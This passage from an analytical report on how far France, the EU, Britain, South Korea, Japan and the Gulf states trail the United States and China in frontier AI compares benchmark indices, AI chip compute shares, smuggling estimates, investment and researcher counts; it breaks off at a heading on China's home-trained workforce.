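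Moonshot's own tests also made Kimi K3 look strong. On the 35 benchmarks that the company published, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 in 30, GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 and Claude Fable 5 in 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026). But developers choose which benchmarks to publish, and Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models in the British and American government hacking test described earlier, which Moonshot did not choose.

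American developers soon moved ahead again. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3 of its index in September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 53, and the next four models were also American, with scores from 51 to 47. The best Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored somewhere between 47 and 42, the score of GLM-5.3 Flash. Within two months, Kimi K3 had fallen from third place to seventh or lower. The best supported estimate of China's lag in the second half of 2026 is about four to seven months, and the lag is nearer seven when several months have passed since a major Chinese release.

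### France

Mistral is the only EU developer with a model near the top of either index, so its results are effectively those of both France and the EU. Epoch's September data can be used to compare France with the United States and China at several dates, using the best model each had released by then.

| Date | United States | China | France | China's gap | France's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
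| 24 July 2024 | 130.0 | 125.3 | 127.5 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| 7 May 2025 | 147.1 | 139.7 | 135.3 | 7.3 | 11.7 |
| 28 April 2026 | 161.7 | 151.0 | 142.5 | 10.7 | 19.2 |
| 1 September 2026 | 162.5 | 157.3 | 142.5 | 5.2 | 20.0 |

Mistral released a model on each of the first three dates. In the summer of 2024, Mistral Large 2 was ahead of every Chinese model in the index and only 2.5 points behind the best American one. The margins of error overlap, so France and China may have been level. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 passed Mistral that September, and reasoning models then opened a much wider gap. Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, was no better than OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, which put France about 16 months behind.

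The index starts in January 2023, so it cannot supply the missing record from before the export controls.

Mistral Large 4, announced in October 2026, is much better. Mistral said that it would be the strongest open-weight model outside China, according to Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's ML4 as it bets on EU sovereignty* (2026). Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 38. According to Downing's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (2026), that made it the best model from any country except the United States and China, but it was behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

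The American leaders had scored 53 in September, 15 points more. The two scores come from versions 4.3 and 4.3.2 of the index, which contain the same tests and differ only in some of the AI judges and in how the company turns their verdicts into ratings. They are comparable enough to give a rough gap, unlike scores from before and after the change to version 5.0. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives Large 4 a 26, and the company lists the model's predecessor, Mistral Large 3, at 9.

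Epoch's September data are too old to include Large 4, but its score can be roughly estimated from another model's. The August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 36 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index and 155.2 on Epoch's index. Large 4 scored 38 on the Intelligence Index, so it might score about 156 on Epoch's. The American frontier passed 155.2 in February 2026 and 156.2 in March, so Large 4 would have been seven or eight months behind when it came out. This estimate depends mainly on one model, whose own Epoch score could be wrong by two points, and models do not always do equally well on both indices. Still, it suggests that Mistral halved its lag in about five months. If so, using Europe's lag from the spring of 2026 would overstate how far behind Mistral was by the autumn.

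### South Korea, Japan and the Gulf

South Korea ranked third early in 2026, behind the United States and China, but Mistral's Large 4 result moved France ahead of it in October. If Large 4 was the best model outside the United States and China, no Korean, Japanese, Emirati or Saudi model that Artificial Analysis had tested by then scored above 38. Each of these countries was therefore at least about 15 points behind the American leaders on that version of the index, and possibly far more.

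Epoch's data are little help in measuring how far South Korea, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates trail the United States. The September table has no Korean, Japanese or Saudi models, and its only Emirati entries are four Falcon models from the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi. The best, Falcon-180B from September 2023, scored 111.7, and the newest, Falcon 2 11B from May 2024, scored 109.1.

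Falcon-180B was 14.5 points behind GPT-4 when it came out, but for about two weeks it was ahead of every Chinese model in the index. The index leaves out some Chinese chatbots of the time, including Baidu's, so China may not have been behind the UAE. Still, Falcon-180B shows that the UAE could train a respectable model by the standards of 2023.

Today the same score is 50.8 points below Claude Fable 5. That gap doesn't establish a lag of several years, because Epoch can score only models that have results on enough public benchmarks. Its table lacks newer Emirati models such as K2-Think, so the UAE's present ability could be much higher than the old score suggests. For the same reason, a missing Japanese or Saudi score is not equivalent to a score of zero.

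Language may also lower the scores of these countries' models. The Intelligence Index is mainly in English, and Artificial Analysis tests Japanese, Korean, Arabic and other languages separately. A model built by a Japanese company for Japanese paperwork could handle that paperwork well and still rank low. This matters less when comparing frontier capability, since the leading American and Chinese models also work in many languages, but it makes the index a poor guide to how useful a national model is in its own country.

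### Which country Google DeepMind belongs to

Britain's lag depends almost entirely on who gets the credit for Google DeepMind. The company's headquarters are in London, where its founders started it in 2010, but Google, a Californian company, bought it in 2014 and later merged its own main AI research team into it. Using Epoch's September scores, the two obvious rules give very different results:

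| Rule | Best British model | Score | Points behind Claude Fable 5 | First American model to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's headquarters | Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 157.1 | 5.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 |
| Owner's nationality | Stable Beluga 2 (July 2023) | 116.8 | 45.7 | GPT-4, March 2023 |

On 1 September 2026, Britain was six months behind if models are counted by where their developer is headquartered, and about three and a half years behind if they are counted by who owns the developer. The best British-owned model in the table is only partly British, because the London company Stability AI made it by further training Meta's Llama 2. As with the UAE, the score is from 2023, and the country may be able to do better now.

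Epoch's data from December 2025 list Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom, but its data from May 2026 list the company under the United States alone. Epoch's statement that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States depends on counting the company as at least partly American. If companies are classified by headquarters alone, Britain held the frontier for about three weeks, from the release of Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December.

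Whether Gemini counts as British or American affects the whole comparison with China, because Europe here includes the United Kingdom. If Gemini is British, Europe's best model on 1 September scored 157.1 and China's scored 157.3, so they were virtually tied. Europe would then be a region that has free access to chips and does as well as China. If Gemini is American, Europe's best score was Mistral's 142.5, and China was almost 15 points ahead.

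The better rule depends on the question. Headquarters are a reasonable guide to whether a country has people who can build a frontier model, although many of Google DeepMind's researchers work in California. Ownership is a better guide to whether a country's own companies can pay for the computing and earn the money back, because Google provides DeepMind with its money, chips and customers. The claim that Europe lags despite having access to chips is about European companies and their means, so ownership is the better rule for testing it. But counting DeepMind as American under that rule does not show that Europe lacks the talent to build a frontier model.

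Some models, such as K2-Think, are built on foreign ones. A measure of what a country can train for itself should count only the improvement over the foreign model, and neither index reports that improvement.

### What the best model's score leaves out

A country's best score depends only on its top developer. In Epoch's September data, five Chinese developers (Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax) each have a model that scores higher than Mistral Medium 3.5. Without Moonshot, China's best score would have been 156.4 instead of 157.3. The EU's best score depends on Mistral alone. In the July ranking from Artificial Analysis, four American developers and two Chinese ones score above 50, and none from any other country do.

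With several strong developers, a country's score is less subject to luck, so China's lag is a better measure of the country than France's.

The scores also don't show how many people a developer can serve. A tester runs a model on only a few thousand tasks, and the result is the same whether the developer has enough chips for ten thousand users or a hundred million. A chip shortage could leave a country's best score almost unchanged while forcing its companies to ration access, charge more or turn customers away.

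The scores also don't show speed or cost. At its medium setting, Mistral Large 4 takes an average of 14.8 minutes per Intelligence Index task, compared with 1.7 minutes for the much weaker Mistral Small 4. Large 4 scores 23 at medium and 26 at high. Much of a reasoning model's performance comes from computing it does after training, while it works on each answer. A country with few chips may have enough computing power for this in a test but not for millions of daily users.

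## Capital and the chips it buys

In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 advanced chips to South Korea's government and several of its largest companies, and no American rule prevented the sale. In June 2026 *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), still listed South Korea among the American allies with no major concentration of AI chips publicly known to be in operation. Besides permission to buy chips, a working cluster needs billions of dollars, a site, a grid connection and a company that expects to earn the money back. The comparison countries have had permission for years, but most of them have bought few chips.

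### Where the chips are

Counting chips is misleading because some are many times more powerful than others. Researchers usually convert them into H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does so by comparing how many simple (8-bit) operations each chip can perform per second:

*H100-equivalents = number of chips × (operations per second of that chip ÷ operations per second of an H100)*

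Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This unit doesn't account for memory or interconnect, so it only roughly measures a chip's practical usefulness.

Almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the last step of manufacture, so customs records show where most of them go next. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combined these records with estimates of China's own production and found that 72 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Europe, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf share the remaining 18 per cent with Malaysia, India, Canada and every other country, so the comparison countries together have at most a quarter as much as the United States.

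The American share of the world's AI compute is still growing. It reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), who used the same data in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the compute, so the average chip there is about half as powerful as one elsewhere.

The best available figure for Europe is about 5 per cent, down from 6 or 7 per cent in early 2025. It comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future in AI. The forecast draws on a list of known European AI data centres of 10 megawatts or more. The list could be missing some sites, and ordinary data centres also hold some AI chips.

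The 5 per cent may already be too high. The forecast puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, and 5 per cent of that is about 1.5 gigawatts. In the forecast, Europe reaches about 2 gigawatts by the end of the year. On its assumption that world capacity more than doubles annually, Europe's known sites would then make up only about 3 per cent of the total. A low share would also fit Winter-Levy's comparison, in which all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

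Europe 2031 measures compute by the electrical power of data centres, which overstates China's share because Chinese chips do less work per watt. China has 11.5 per cent of the world's AI capacity by power but only about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents. Neither figure includes smuggled chips. Europe's share is about the same by either measure, since its data centres use the same chips as American ones.

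### Owners and users

A country can host a large part of an industry that foreigners own. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records each country's positions by where companies have their headquarters and by where they operate. Switzerland has nine positions by headquarters but only one by operations, while Vietnam has one by headquarters and four by operations. Liu and Turobov add that hosting a company's headquarters or operations doesn't give a government control.

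American companies own a larger share of the world's AI compute than is located in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone owned 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. They often build abroad, so they own some of the 5 per cent located in Europe. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much, but Europe's own companies must have less than 5 per cent.

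The owner is often not the user either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, which own the chips and sell time on them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each of five American developers was using in December 2025, whoever owned it:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
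| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

If Anthropic could reach the frontier on rented chips, a European company could in principle do the same, even if the chips were in Texas. A European developer is therefore limited by how much compute it can afford, not by how much is located in Europe. Location matters more for Chinese developers, who could legally use the best chips only by renting them abroad.

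### Smuggled chips and China's total

Customs records don't identify smuggled chips, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number in two ways. One starts with chips that went missing outside China on their way to a legitimate buyer. Indictments and investigative journalism from 2024 and 2025 describe cases involving almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduces that number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of diverted compute is discovered, a rate based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are discovered. This gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

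The other estimate starts with dealers in China, who sell banned chips fairly openly because Chinese law doesn't forbid it. Epoch multiplies the number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then adds some for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gives a median of 700,000. Epoch combines the two estimates into one of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, and is 90 per cent confident that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

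Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of the alleged diversions. In the larger, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment specifies $510 million worth that arrived, but also says that most of the front company's servers went to China. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents computing to Chinese customers. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies that its chips reached China (Croucher, 2026, *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*), and Epoch allows that none may have.

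Other estimates are similar. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes an estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025, and an analyst at ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch used the same work for its count of dealers.

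Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade figures can disagree for reasons other than smuggling, but if smuggling explains most of this gap, this route alone accounts for well over half of Epoch's low estimate.

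According to Epoch, the 300,000 H100-equivalents in known cases equal about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic supply of about 1.2 million. Epoch also says that its median estimate of 660,000 was about 3 per cent of the world's compute, which implies a world total of about 22 million.

| Smuggling by the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents smuggled | China's total | Share of the world |
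|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.2 million | 5% |
| Low estimate | 290,000 | 1.5 million | 7% |
| Median estimate | 660,000 | 1.9 million | 8% |
| High estimate | 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 13% |

Europe's 5 per cent share of 22 million is 1.1 million, so China's legal and domestic supply alone was about as large as Europe's total. Including the median estimate of smuggling, China had about 70 per cent more than Europe. If Europe's share were 7 per cent, China would still be ahead at the median estimate and level at the low one. The customs data also put China ahead, at about 10 per cent.

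China probably has more AI compute under export controls than Europe has without them. The gap is wider when chips are counted by owner, since Chinese companies own most of the chips in China and American companies own some of the chips in Europe. The comparison also leaves out the compute that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia and elsewhere.

China still has little compute by American standards. The median estimate of its total was only slightly more than OpenAI alone was using, and that compute is spread over many sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026 were in China. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. A developer that needs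 one enormous cluster for training can't simply combine small ones in different provinces.

### Why the other countries bought so little

Chips cost about the same everywhere, and in Winter-Levy's financial model, chips and other computing equipment make up most of the cost of building a data centre. Cheap land and labour therefore save little, and only a very large subsidy would change where companies build. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2 per cent of the country's economic output, while companies and governments worldwide will spend almost $1 trillion.

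Governments used to own many of the most powerful AI computers, but companies' share of capacity rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to more than 80 per cent in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Few governments would pay for the leading machine of 2030, which the paper projects will cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power.

The usual measure of AI capital is private investment in AI companies. Stanford University's AI Index puts it at $285.9 billion for the United States in 2025, $12.4 billion for China, and less than $6 billion each for the United Kingdom, France and Germany. The American figure is 23 times the Chinese one, while the three European countries together may have come close to China or even passed it. On these numbers alone, those three countries combined should have been able to afford about as much compute as China.

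But the figures leave out what established companies spend from their own profits. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips in little more than a year before Washington restricted them in April 2025, according to Epoch's smuggling study. That is more than all of China's private AI investment for 2025. Most of the money came from companies such as ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which can buy chips with profits from advertising, games and shopping instead of venture capital. In February 2025 Alibaba alone promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Europe has no internet companies of that size, so its private investment figure leaves out much less.

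China's money also bought less compute because of the controls. The $18 billion spent on H20s bought the equivalent of only 220,000 H100s, at about $82,000 each. Without the controls, the same sum would have bought 720,000 H100s at the price of about $25,000 that CSIS used, as it would have for a European company. This comparison understates the H20, whose fast memory makes it better at running models, and the extra Chinese demand would have raised the price of H100s. Even so, the lost compute could be as much as everything that smugglers brought in.

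Investment figures also leave out much of what governments spend, and they count each investment under the country that receives it. Japan is not short of capital for AI, but its largest AI investor, SoftBank, has put tens of billions of dollars into the American developer OpenAI, and that money counts as American investment.

European governments are trying to make up for the missing private money. The European Commission plans seven "gigafactories," large computing centres that governments and companies will fund together. In November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, put their cost at about €30 billion (about $35 billion). That sum covers the whole European Union over several years, while OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026 alone.

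*Europe 2031* forecasts that the continent's AI capacity will grow tenfold to almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, if companies and governments complete most of the projects they have announced. But Europe's share would rise to 8 per cent in 2028 and then fall to just over 5 per cent by 2031, because the rest of the world is building too. To reach 15 per cent, Europe would have to decide in 2026 to build far more, and most of the extra capacity would arrive only in 2030 or 2031.

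Slow construction also discourages investors. Winter-Levy estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, over 5 per cent of its value. Doubling its electricity price would cost it less. Germany has the longest delays of any country in the model and comes last in the ranking. These delays help explain why companies build elsewhere, but a German developer could still rent chips in another country if it had the money.

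### Mistral: researchers with little money

Mistral's founders already knew how to train large models when they left Google DeepMind and Meta, but their company has raised far less money than OpenAI. Its first funding round, in June 2023, raised €105 million. Microsoft had reportedly committed $10 billion to OpenAI that January. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) a year later. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in one round earlier in 2026, about 35 times as much.

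€3 billion would buy Mistral about 200,000 H100-equivalents at $18,000 each, if it spent nothing on salaries, buildings or electricity. OpenAI was using nearly twice as many at the end of 2024 and almost nine times as many a year later. The money would cover less than four weeks of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. It would also buy less than a third of the compute that smugglers had brought into China, according to Epoch's median estimate.

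Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, also started in 2023 and hired researchers from the leading laboratories, but it had far more money to spend. By the end of 2025 it was using about 615,000 H100-equivalents, three times what Mistral's entire 2026 round could buy. A new company with enough money could therefore assemble one of the world's largest AI clusters in less than three years. But Musk's fortune and reputation made that money unusually easy to raise, and few other founders could have raised as much, even in California.

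Mistral's lack of capital is a cause of its lag, but also partly a result of it. Investors put $122 billion into OpenAI in 2026 because it already had around a billion users and fast-growing revenue. A company that falls behind has less to show investors, so it raises less and buys fewer chips for its next model. European start-ups also find it harder to raise very large late-stage funding rounds at home. But OpenAI already had its $10 billion commitment when Mistral was founded, so Mistral was short of money before it had a chance to fall behind.

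Mistral nevertheless did well with what it had. Large 4, probably seven or eight months behind the American frontier, came out only a month after the €3 billion round, so little of that money can have gone into training it. A good team can evidently stay within a year of the leaders on a small fraction of their budget, with help from published research and open-weight models. If money were the only thing holding Mistral back, the new funds should narrow the gap further in 2027, unless the American companies, with their much larger budgets, advance faster.

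### The Gulf: money with few researchers

Unlike Mistral, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have state funds that manage trillions of dollars, plentiful energy, and governments that can approve a large site quickly. In Winter-Levy's model, the UAE ranks alongside the United States as the best place in the world to build a data centre, mainly because projects there start operating soon.

Their models have been modest. The Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon-180B on up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon. That was about a sixth as many chips as OpenAI had used for GPT-4, although the institute's government could have paid for more. K2-Think, released in 2025, is adapted from a Chinese model. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, offers a chatbot based on ALLaM, an Arabic model. ALLaM has 34 billion parameters, about an eightieth as many as Kimi K3, so nobody would expect it to compete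 at the frontier.

In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and its American partners announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Europe 2031 lists three Saudi projects of 1.5, 1 and 1 gigawatts. These plans total 8.5 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the world's AI data-centre capacity at the start of 2026. Most of the planned capacity hasn't been built yet. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus in 2026, and Europe 2031 warns that projects of several gigawatts are riskier in such countries than in the United States or Europe. American officials also took until November 2025 to approve up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain.

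In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and the fighting disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the Gulf's oil and gas. In April Epoch judged that a long crisis there probably wouldn't stop data centre construction worldwide but could slow it and interrupt Gulf investment in AI. If the war delayed Emirati projects by a year and a half, the UAE would fall to fourth place in Winter-Levy's ranking. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly see such sites as targets. Investors may therefore want a higher return for the risk of further attacks.

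The Gulf had no frontier model when the war began, so the war can't explain why it lacked one. A lack of money can't explain it either, because Gulf investors were helping to pay for American models. MGX, an investment fund backed by Abu Dhabi, owns part of OpenAI and was one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres in the United States. For an investor who wants a stake in the best AI, buying shares in OpenAI is quicker and safer than trying to build a rival.

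So far, Gulf capital has paid for some respectable small models, shares in American companies and a stake in some very large data centres that are still under construction, but it hasn't produced a developer that can train a frontier model. This is fairly strong evidence that money isn't enough by itself, but the largest programmes are still young. Humain was founded in May 2025, and xAI, whose team already knew how to train large models, took more than a year and a half to build one of the world's largest clusters. The new data centres won't necessarily help local developers, since the first gigawatt of capacity in Abu Dhabi is for OpenAI.

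## Talent and where it works

The Gulf's experience suggests that money is of little use without skilled people, but people are harder to count than chips. A Peking University graduate who works for Google in Zurich counts toward China's total by place of training, Switzerland's by workplace, and America's by employer. Counts by training show what a country's universities can produce, and counts by workplace show whom a local company might hire. The employer matters most for explaining whose models are best, because it supplies the chips, chooses the projects and owns the results, but counting by employer is also the hardest of the three.

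### Where researchers train and work

The largest recent count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They traced 10,280 of the 25,677 authors with papers accepted at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious AI conferences. The authors entered their own career histories on the website that handles submissions, according to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. Of those traced, 57 per cent took their first degree in China and 13 per cent in the United States, while 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States. In 2022, 27 per cent worked in China and 46 per cent in the United States.

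Europe outside the United Kingdom had 706 of these researchers, South Korea 487 and the United Kingdom 312, according to Herald Economy's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026). Europe kept only 60 per cent of those it had trained, compared with 69 per cent for China, 77 for South Korea and 89 for the United States. It had trained about 660 and kept about 400, so around 300 of its 706 must have come from elsewhere. Europe therefore has slightly more of these researchers than it trained, whereas China trained 5,903 and has 4,174.

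The Economist counted only each paper's first author, who has usually done most of the work and is often a doctoral student. The table compares its figures with those from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which counts people outside China who have published AI research, data or models. Some of the per-head figures are the published counts divided by population.

| Where they work | NeurIPS first authors, 2025 | First authors per million people | AI Index researchers per 100,000 people |
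|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,152 | 1.5 | not covered |
| United States | 1,810 | 5.3 | 65 |
| EU and UK | 780 | 1.5 | at least 30 |
| South Korea | 244 | 4.7 | 12 |
| Japan | 76 | 0.6 | 5 |
| UAE | 28 | 2.5 | 28 |
| Saudi Arabia | 10 | 0.3 | 10 |

China has no more first authors per head than Europe. Its advantage is that 1.4 billion people live in one country and mostly share one language, so a developer in Beijing can recruit from all of them. South Korea has three times as many first authors per head as China but only a ninth as many in total.

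The last column is unreliable for East Asia. South Korea had more first authors than Germany, yet the AI Index counts about 6,000 researchers in South Korea and 48,500 in Germany. The Index probably misses many South Korean researchers, and perhaps many Japanese ones too. South Korea also ranks third in Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, which counts every author of every paper. By that method, China's lead over the United States is a third instead of a fifth, but one prolific researcher is counted 25 times.

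All the NeurIPS figures probably overstate China's strength in AI talent. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while many of America's best researchers work for companies that publish little. Google, Microsoft and Meta were all among the ten largest workplaces in the 2022 data. By 2025 only Google remained, in seventh place, possibly because American companies are publishing less rather than employing fewer researchers.

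### The fall in migration to the United States

According to the AI Index, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. The underlying data appear to show net flow (arrivals minus departures). The 12-month average of American net flow fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

Net migration can fall sharply even when the number of arrivals changes little. Suppose that 1,000 researchers arrive and 700 leave, for a net gain of 300. If arrivals then fall by 10 per cent to 900 and departures rise to 870, the net gain falls by 90 per cent to 30. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) finds that international moves by people with doctorates fell by 19 per cent in a year. That figure covers all fields and many countries, so it can't confirm or refute the AI Index, but one might expect gross migration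 to change by about that much.

Still, the United States seems to have become less attractive to AI talent. *Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026) used public career profiles of 1.6 million AI professionals and found that, for the first time in years, more of them were moving from the United States to Europe than the other way. Its data, like the AI Index's, leave out China's own workforce.

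Most of the researchers already in America have stayed. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 Chinese researchers who had NeurIPS papers in 2019 and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. The Carnegie Endowment's sample includes 2,300 people who trained abroad and work in the United States, but only 155 who trained in the United States and work abroad. These moves took place over whole careers, so a year or two of low migration hardly changes the total. The recent fall in migration can't explain which countries were ahead in 2026, though it could matter a great deal by 2035.

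The Gulf states are slowly gaining researchers. On the AI Index's measure, Saudi Arabia's net flow in 2025 was 3.1 and the UAE's was 2.6. Japan's was zero, and South Korea was losing researchers.

### Europe's researchers and their American employers

Europe trails the United States in AI despite having a similarly large technical workforce. Each has about 328,000 people in technical AI jobs, according to *The Talent Paradox*, a set of slides from the Dutch technology investor Prosus. Europe falls behind on narrower measures, with 89 per cent as many AI researchers as the United States in the same data, about 70 per cent as many in the AI Index, and 43 per cent as many NeurIPS first authors. The sources don't all define Europe in the same way, but the figures suggest that it has plenty of AI engineers and fewer top researchers.

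American companies employ some of Europe's best AI researchers without moving them to California. Pärson (2026), in *Europe has the talent and funding to win at AI*, calls Google's London office and Meta's Paris laboratory "talent absorption mechanisms." OpenAI opened an office in Zurich in December 2024 with three researchers it had hired from Google DeepMind, and Meta hired all three six months later.

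The seven American technology giants together employ only 4 per cent of Europe's AI staff, or about 13,000 people, according to Prosus' data, although the three largest employers of AI staff in Europe are American. In the United States, the seven employ 21 per cent of AI staff, or about 69,000 people. The largest European employers are consultancies and industrial companies, which mostly apply AI to existing businesses. Europe's main problem may therefore be that it has no technology giants of its own to hire these people.

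The 4 per cent may still include a large share of the Europeans who could train a frontier model. Google DeepMind's London staff, for example, work on Google's models, whichever country is credited with them. The published counts do not separate the few people who could train a frontier model from the hundreds of thousands of other AI workers, so the share of them who work for American companies is unknown.

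The evidence on pay is mostly anecdotal. Pärson, whose firm invests in European start-ups that compete with American technology giants for staff, estimates that the giants can offer two to three times the market rate, plus shares that are easy to sell. At the extreme, Meta has offered more than $100 million to attract the best researchers, according to Grimm's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*. But Lucas Beyer, one of the three it hired from Zurich, denied reports that they had received signing bonuses of that size.

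A company with more chips has good reason to pay more for the same researcher. Grimm puts Meta's 2026 spending on chips at $125 billion, so a researcher who made its computing 1 per cent more efficient would save it $1.25 billion. The same improvement would save Mistral only $35 million, even if it spent its entire latest funding round on compute. A $100 million offer is less than 0.1 per cent of Meta's chip budget but almost 3 per cent of Mistral's round.

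Chips and high pay don't guarantee success. At the end of 2025 Meta probably had more than half as much compute as all of China, but Grimm wrote in June 2026 that Meta was still failing to catch up with the leaders.

### Experience of very large training runs

Training on thousands of chips involves problems that seldom arise in small experiments. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, hardware faults and other unplanned problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Engineers had to find each fault and restart quickly because the whole cluster sat idle until they did. Engineers also have to notice when a run is going wrong even though it hasn't stopped, and decide whether to go back to an earlier version of the model. University groups rarely get to practise this because they don't have clusters that large.

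Researchers can learn only part of the skill of building AI models from published work. The AI Index reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as the size of the training data for several of their largest models. Companies made 87 of the 95 models on their own, while universities made one.

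The same list gives a rough idea of where engineers get this experience. For 2025, it includes 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from France and the United Kingdom. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, and not all of them needed a large training run. But if the list is even roughly right, engineers in China had far more chances to practise than engineers at European companies.

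Some AI researchers in Europe gained their experience on American clusters. Meta's Paris laboratory developed the first Llama model, and two of its developers later co-founded Mistral. Google DeepMind's staff in London have worked on models near the frontier for years. Europe's own companies could draw on these people if they were willing to leave and investors would back them.

Two start-ups suggest that this is becoming easier. Yann LeCun, who left Meta after more than a decade, based AMI Labs in Paris. David Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Each company raised about $1 billion in 2026. LeCun had spent most of his career in the United States but chose Europe for his company.

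But LeCun and Silver are two of the best-known researchers in the world, and their success with investors is weak evidence of what a less famous engineer could raise. At $18,000 each, $1 billion would buy about 55,000 H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. AMI Labs works on models that learn how the physical world behaves, and Ineffable Intelligence works on systems that learn by trial and error instead of from human writing. Neither company set out to build a better chatbot, so even if both succeed, Europe's scores on the usual indices might not change for years.

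### China's home-trained workforce

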